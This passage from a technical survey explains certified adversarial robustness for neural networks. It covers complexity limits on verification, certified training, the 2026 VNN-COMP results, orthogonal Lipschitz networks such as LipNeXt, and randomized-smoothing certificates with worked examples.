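NP-completeness describes the worst case, and even networks that encode NP-complete problems can be manageable to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100.

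NP-completeness also doesn't show how much time the worst case must take. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless P equals NP, but it doesn't rule out slower algorithms whose running time is still less than exponential. To get more precise bounds, researchers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. For a network with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and a description of $N$ bits, an existing algorithm takes roughly $N^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps to decide whether the output is ever positive. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) showed that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent below the order of $(\ell + d)^2$.

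In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they aren't necessarily false. The limit on the exponent for network verification is now an open question. Katz and colleagues' result still stands, because it never relied on the hypothesis.

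The new 3-SAT algorithm is unlikely to make verifiers faster. Fortnow points out that it doesn't help with many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would probably do the same. Even for 3-SAT, Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning. Practical solvers use that technique to avoid repeating failed searches, and the network verifier NeuralSAT builds on it.

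### Training networks for proof

Networks from ordinary or adversarial training are usually hard to verify, even when they resist every known attack. Certified training makes the proof part of the training objective. Where adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, the simplest certified method minimises an upper bound. Interval propagation gives a lowest possible margin $\underline{m}_j$ over each rival class $j$, and the loss becomes

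$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

Because this is an upper bound, a value below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) certifies the prediction. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.2, the true worst-case loss is 0.60, but the interval bound is 0.80. The prediction is robust, but training would still change the weights.

Training can lower the interval loss by increasing the true margin or by making the intervals more accurate. The network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 0.4$ has the same margin as the original at every input within 0.25 of $(1, 0.5)$, but it doesn't rely on two neurons cancelling each other's dependence on $x_1$. Intervals therefore give its exact minimum and certify the full radius of 0.3. Interval training favours weights like these, for which the interval bound is nearly exact.

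Tighter linear bounds are better for checking a finished network, but in practice training with them gives worse networks than training with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimise and introduce discontinuities. CROWN's usual rule, for example, switches the slope of the lower line between 0 and 1 when $u$ passes $-l$, so a tiny change in a weight can make the loss jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights. Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks on which interval propagation is tight, and that other relaxations don't have this effect.

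Interval training alone restricts the weights so much that accuracy suffers. The leading methods therefore mix it with an attack. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises

$$(1 - \lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ is the loss on an adversarial example and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the interval term. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only over a small box around an adversarial example. A low value of either loss proves nothing, because neither is an upper bound on the worst case. The proof comes afterwards, from a complete verifier.

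Melis and colleagues use a similar mixture, but their attack term trains the network to match the output of an adversarially trained teacher. They tested it on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced the weight of the interval term from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply when the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

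The best CIFAR-10 results come from different methods at the two usual radii:

| Radius | Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals alone | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | Teacher and intervals (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, as reported by Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | Intervals alone | 48.51% | 35.28% |
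| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, as reported by Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| 8/255 | Teacher and intervals (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods certify about ten percentage points more images than intervals alone and are much more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, they hardly improve certified accuracy, with the best ReLU network only 0.56 points ahead of plain interval training. SortNet leads because its design limits how quickly the outputs can change, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats such methods as the clear leaders at this radius.

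In Melis and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and the certifiable student have the same architecture, so comparing them shows how much accuracy is lost to certification. At a radius of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and the student 79.21%. At 8/255, the teacher classified 73.55% correctly and the student 53.69%, a loss of nearly 20 points. Accuracy under attack fell by only about 4 and 5 points. Most of the loss is therefore on ordinary inputs, which matters for a system that rarely faces an attacker. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the student lost only 0.22 points of standard accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and reached 98.53% certified accuracy.

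Certified accuracy is also much lower on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, the best network that Ladner and colleagues list has 28.35% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255, which is a single brightness step.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows most clearly what verifiers can handle. In 2026, thirteen tools competed in the regular track on 24 benchmarks, which contained 467 networks and 3,373 instances in total. An extended track had six more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted for. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks the year before.

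Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks and set a time limit for each instance, typically between 20 seconds and several minutes. Tools earn no extra points for finishing early. The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

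| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, had also won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, both described above, and runs them on a graphics processor. It solved 94% of the regular instances. Vibecheck, a new entrant, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

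SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a basic program that one of the organisers entered as a baseline. It runs a projected gradient attack and then tries linear bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branching and other refinements therefore matter mainly for proofs. Some benchmarks exaggerate the difference, however, because their designers removed every instance that plain CROWN could verify.

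Penalties matter because a verifier is a program that may contain errors, and those errors can make its certificates wrong. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples where standard attacks would miss them. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

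The benchmarks also covered properties other than the robustness of image classifiers, such as whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, whether predicted settings for a power grid respect its physical limits, and whether a network that looks up database records stays within a given error. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, concerns collision warnings for aircraft, and three tools solved it completely.

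### Network size and time limits

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. The properties covered changes to as little as one pixel and as much as the whole image. Another benchmark included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier had to consider only five inputs.

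Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as the winner's results on some of the image benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 80.0% |
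| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The winner left more than a third of the vision transformer instances unsolved, even though these networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 and the radius was only 1/255. The benchmark's designers had already made the networks shallower and narrower so that verification would be feasible. Transformers contain operations other than ReLU, including products of two values that both depend on the input, and these are harder to bound with linear functions.

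Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, although it finished tenth overall. The benchmark is a weak test of soundness because its designers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an adversarial example. A tool that wrongly declared a property true would therefore probably escape a penalty. ACT did receive penalties on two other benchmarks.

On the traffic-sign networks, the winner solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. The radii ranged from 1 to 15 brightness levels, and many of the properties were false.

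How a network is written also affects how long a proof takes. For one benchmark, Li and Nguyen rewrote existing networks to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 78% and NNV 48%. The number of neurons that need splitting can therefore matter more than the function the network computes.

Timeouts remain common even for networks trained to be verifiable. To build a benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. The competition then used 60 instances of varying difficulty, with an average limit of six minutes, and the winner solved 63% of them.

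These unanswered cases can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in Kaulen's tests was 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of that network's images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of images unresolved for the same reason. The true robust accuracy on the test set is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

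## Networks built to have limited sensitivity

A verifier analyses a trained network one input at a time and may not finish within its time limit. The alternative is to design the network so that small changes to any input can change its scores only slightly. Certifying an input then takes one ordinary run of the network, a subtraction and a division. SortNet limits sensitivity in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but most networks of this kind use the $\ell_2$ norm.

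### From limited sensitivity to a certificate

A list of scores $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L \, \|x' - x\|_2.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and any upper bound on it is enough for a certificate. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $j$ a rival, and let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The margin is then $(e_y - e_j)^\top F$. If the input changes by $\delta$, the margin changes by at most

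$$\|e_y - e_j\|_2 \, \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\, L \, \|\delta\|_2.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. If $M$ is the margin over the runner-up, no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used this formula to certify networks. Because $L$ applies to every input, an operator can certify each new image as it arrives.

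A large margin is not useful without a small $L$. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. Reducing $L$ by rescaling the scores does not help, because dividing every score by ten also divides the margin by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Designers therefore usually fix $L$ at 1 and try to increase the margin.

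### Why multiplying layer constants is pessimistic

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the product of its layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. A ReLU's constant is 1, and an affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

In the two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers, the weights are

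$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = (1, -1).$$

Both matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of their norms is 2. This network outputs the margin itself rather than a list of scores, so the extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$ isn't needed. At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the margin is 0.6, and the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $0.6/2 = 0.3$. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at $(1, 0.2)$, which is 0.3 away.

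The bound is exact here because $W_1$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so $W_1$ stretches all directions equally, including the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. Most weight matrices don't have this property. Suppose someone multiplies the second neuron's input weights by 10 and divides its output weight by 10:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 10 & -10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = (1, -0.1).$$

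The network still computes the same function, but the product of the norms rises to about 14.2 and the certified radius falls to 0.042. The first layer now stretches one direction far more than the other, and the second layer largely cancels the difference. Multiplying the norms ignores this cancellation. These errors multiply across layers, so overestimating by a factor of two at each of 20 layers makes the final bound about a million times too large.

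If every weight matrix is orthogonal, each has a norm of exactly 1 and so does their product. ReLUs can still make the bound somewhat loose, because they can shorten vectors. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of numbers so that the larger comes first. This only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length.

### Keeping weights orthogonal during training

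An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each weight matrix, so an orthogonal matrix generally does not stay orthogonal. Researchers prevent this in three ways.

**A penalty.** The training loss includes an extra term such as

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \, \| W^\top W - I \|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, scaled by $\beta/2$. It is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal. However, it competes with the classification loss, so the weights usually end up only close to orthogonal. A valid certificate then needs a separate upper bound on each layer's norm.

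**Parameterization.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $V$, and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal weight matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

This matrix is a reflection, which reverses the part of a vector in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. (The original $W_1$ above is $\sqrt{2}$ times such a reflection, with $V = (1, -1-\sqrt{2})^\top$.) For convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, Lai and colleagues apply the formula to each spatial frequency separately. Some earlier methods approximate an orthogonal matrix by repeated calculation, and they found that one of these methods could produce a layer that wasn't orthogonal, which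 would invalidate the certificate.

**Optimization on the manifold.** The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points off this surface and then moves along it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W \exp(-\alpha A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The exponential of such a matrix $A$ is always orthogonal, so $W_{\text{new}}$ is too. In two dimensions, the step rotates $W$ by a small angle. The network multiplies by $W$ as usual.

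### Training for large margins

For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. Whether the network reaches this margin depends heavily on the loss. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of one loss function. The first setting divided the scores by their standard deviation, which removed any incentive for large margins. The network classified 93.2% of images correctly, but none had a certificate at 36/255. The second setting rewarded larger scores. Standard accuracy fell to 76.8%, and certified accuracy rose to 61.7%.

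A simple margin loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - M\big),$$

where $M$ is now the correct class's margin over its strongest rival. The loss reaches zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a certificate at radius $\epsilon$. Another method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that this class has to win despite a handicap. A loss called EMMA adjusts the handicap for each rival class during training. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't have large margins on every image. Their loss therefore gives less weight to increasing margins that are already comfortable, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

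### LipNeXt and billion-parameter networks

Until recently, networks of this kind were small, and making them larger helped little. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters by optimizing on the manifold of orthogonal matrices. Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so they approximate it with the first few terms of its series, which is accurate when steps are small. Once per pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

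LipNeXt stores a list of numbers, called channels, at each position in the image. Each block of the network then does the following:

1. It adds a learned constant for each position.
2. It mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. It moves one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
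4. It applies $R^\top$ and a second orthogonal matrix, then adds a constant to each channel.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the entry is −1. When they removed the shifts from a CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

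Their largest networks achieved these results:

| Dataset | Parameters | $\ell_2$ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

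The CIFAR-10 rows describe one network, trained with additional synthetic images. The ImageNet rows, for photographs in 1,000 classes, describe two networks that Hu and colleagues trained, one for each radius. Training for the larger radius lowered standard accuracy by 16 points, so no network in the table has both 57.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

Much of the progress on ImageNet seems to come from size. The earlier network in their comparison, which had 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1, had only 51 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, at similar sizes and without synthetic images, LipNeXt was only slightly more accurate than Lai and colleagues' network at radius 36/255 (71.2% against 70.6%), though the gap grew to 3.4 points at 108/255. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9%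 to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers beyond 32 helped much less.

### How small the certified changes are

Within an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, someone could change 1,296 numbers in an 8-bit image by one brightness step each (since $\sqrt{1296} = 36$), and nobody would notice. Those 1,296 numbers make up 42% of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

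At radius 1, by the same calculation, the certificate covers one-step changes to up to 65,025 numbers, or 43% of the photograph. Changing every number by one step would be practically invisible, but the change has a length of about 1.5 and lies outside the certified set. The change that turned the panda into a gibbon was about this size. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so it is also outside the set. The ImageNet certificates therefore exclude many changes too small to see, as well as almost every change a person would notice.

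### Certified accuracy and the amount of data

Limited sensitivity doesn't in principle prevent high certified accuracy. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that, for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, there is a function with the same boundary whose scores give exact certificates. With two classes, for instance, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If inputs from different classes always lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, a function with perfect certified accuracy exists, but it is difficult to learn from examples.

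Lai and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks, which makes it harder to fit the training data with large margins. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that this isn't the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. When they trained on subsets of different sizes, each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points.

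They also explain why robust classifiers might need much more data. Suppose each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and its label depends on them through an arbitrary rule. One further coordinate has a tiny value whose sign also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use the sign of this last coordinate. An attacker can erase that signal with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, and the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

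CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had 9% certified accuracy, which is about chance. Ordinary networks can therefore rely on patterns too faint for a robust network to use.

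Synthetic images help provide the missing data. They raised the certified accuracy of LipNeXt's 256-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. These gains also depend on other data, because the synthetic images were filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. When Prach and Lampert used up to a million synthetic images without enlarging their networks, the improvement eventually levelled off.

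### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt avoids attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information across an image or text. Attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, and the weights depend on products of the elements. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

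A sequence of single numbers is enough to show why. Suppose output $i$ is $\sum_j P_{ij} x_j$, where the weights $P_{ij}$ are proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$ and sum to 1. For the sequence $(0, s, -s)$, the first element is zero, so all three weights are equal and the first output is the mean. If the first element rises slightly, the weights shift towards $s$, and the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

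This rate is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. No constant covers every $s$.

Real images have a limited range of brightness, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. However, the known bounds grow with the magnitude of the inputs and the length of the sequence, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Kim and colleagues proposed basing the attention weights on the distances between elements instead of their dot products. With some restrictions on the weight matrices, this gives a finite constant for inputs of any magnitude, but their $\ell_2$ bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

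Limiting sensitivity has reduced the accuracy of language models too. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention and restricted the weights of a transformer with 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required weights so large that the bound rose to $10^{264}$. The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower, because its internal values stayed small, but a certificate has to use the bound.

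In image classification, replacing attention has worked better than modifying it. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces it with shifts similar to LipNeXt's and reports 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 33.1% for an earlier transformer with distance-based attention. The 63.2% may be too high, because the paper reduces the computed Lipschitz constant at test time to compensate for a technique used in training, a correction it describes as empirical. With synthetic training data the network reached 65.2%, well below the 78.1% of a convolutional network of the same size.

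## Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing limits a classifier's sensitivity without restricting the design of the network inside it. The system classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the label with the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn the share of votes into a certified $\ell_2$ radius. The proof uses only the votes, so the network can be any size and contain any operation, including attention.

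### From votes to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often when every number in the input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \left[ f(x + \varepsilon) = c \right]$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates them:

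1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common class.
2. Classify a much larger number $n$ of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the class's true probability. The chance that the bound is too high is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

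Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The second step needs fresh copies because a class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The lower bound is then just over 0.99, and the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

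### Why the radius is valid

The proof is simplest with two classes, A and B. Suppose $f$ returns A with probability at least $p$ when the noise is centred on $x$. An attacker moves the input by $\delta$, which centres the noise on $x + \delta$. The smoothed classifier still returns A if $f$ does so with probability above one half. The lower bound $p$ is the only known fact about $f$, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that satisfies this bound and is least likely to return A under the shifted noise.

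The worst classifier assigns A to points that are likely before the move and unlikely after it. At a point $z$, the density of the moved noise divided by that of the original noise is

$$\exp\left( \frac{\delta^\top (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with A on the near side. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)

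Measured along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For A to have probability $p$, the boundary must lie $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves A with probability

$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right).$$

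This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1 with at least 63%. With more than two classes, the program treats all rivals as one class, so the same formula applies.

Lécuyer and colleagues had already used noise to certify an ImageNet classifier, but their bound understated the radius. The bound from Cohen and colleagues can't be improved without knowing more about $f$ than the class probabilities, because a flat-boundary classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond the radius. For a linear classifier, the bound gives the exact distance to the boundary. For instance, if the linear margin is $3x_1 - 4x_2 + b = 1.4$, the label stays the same for $\ell_2$ changes below 0.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about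 71.2% of noisy copies keep that label, and the bound is also $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.712) \approx 0.28$.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz networks described above. If $h(x)$ is the probability of class A under noise, the function $\Phi^{-1}(h(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. Dividing the function's value by this bound gives the certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(h(x))$. In smoothing the bound comes from the noise, whereas the designer of a Lipschitz network has to control every layer to get one.

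The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. However, the noise is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only about 0.5 in the direction an attacker chooses.

### Limits from sampling

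Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the probability is 1. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on the probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the radius can't exceed $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives the following limits:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on probability | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
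| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A classifier that always returned the same class would be robust at every distance, but 100,000 votes could certify it only to a distance of 1.91. Ten times as many votes would extend that by only 0.26.

More noise proportionally raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also hides more of the image. In the ImageNet tests in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ had 74.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Its certified accuracy at radius 2 was zero, because 10,000 votes at this noise level can't certify a radius above 1.60. With $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy at radius 2 rose to 24.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 56.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5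 fell to 47.8%.

Sun and colleagues therefore choose the noise level separately for each image. The original proof requires the same $\sigma$ everywhere, but they proved that $\sigma$ only needs to be constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed classifier selects the noise level and certifies that nearby images get the same one. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are added. They also formalized the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

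On ImageNet, this classifier had 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. Each of the two fixed noise levels still does better at one of these radii, so the classifier is a compromise between them. On CIFAR-10, the second classifier made certification about 60% slower.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still give a different answer after a tiny change to the same image, so an operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network alone has no guarantee.

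Prediction can use fewer noisy copies than certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction. The program abstains when the vote is too close to identify the most probable class with the required confidence. On unaltered images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate without leaving the certified radius by moving the image to a point where the leading class has only slightly more than half of the votes. The certificate guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within the radius, but not that a finite vote will produce an answer.

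Sampling can also produce false certificates. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, there could be about 50 among 50,000 images. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes far more noisy copies. The second claim seems overstated. When the votes are unanimous, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes only twice as many copies for the same radius, because $0.001^{1/n}$ equals $0.000001^{1/(2n)}$. But no finite number of copies can reduce the chance of a false certificate to zero, so an operator who needs certainty has to use a deterministic method.

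Finally, the noise must have the distribution that the proof assumes. A program that added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 but used 0.5 in the formula would report a radius of 1.16 when the votes supported only 0.93. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also specify that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the change. If the system reused noise, the vote would be a fixed function of the image, and an attacker who knew the noise could search for a change that altered the result.

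### Denoising with diffusion models

A large radius requires a base classifier that recognises images under heavy noise. Classifiers trained on clean photographs do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to use existing classifiers without retraining them, by placing a denoising network in front. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier $f$. A poor denoiser lowers accuracy but can't invalidate a certificate. With the denoisers available then, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

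Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Developers train these image generators to recover a clean image $x$ from a noisy version

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \varepsilon,$$

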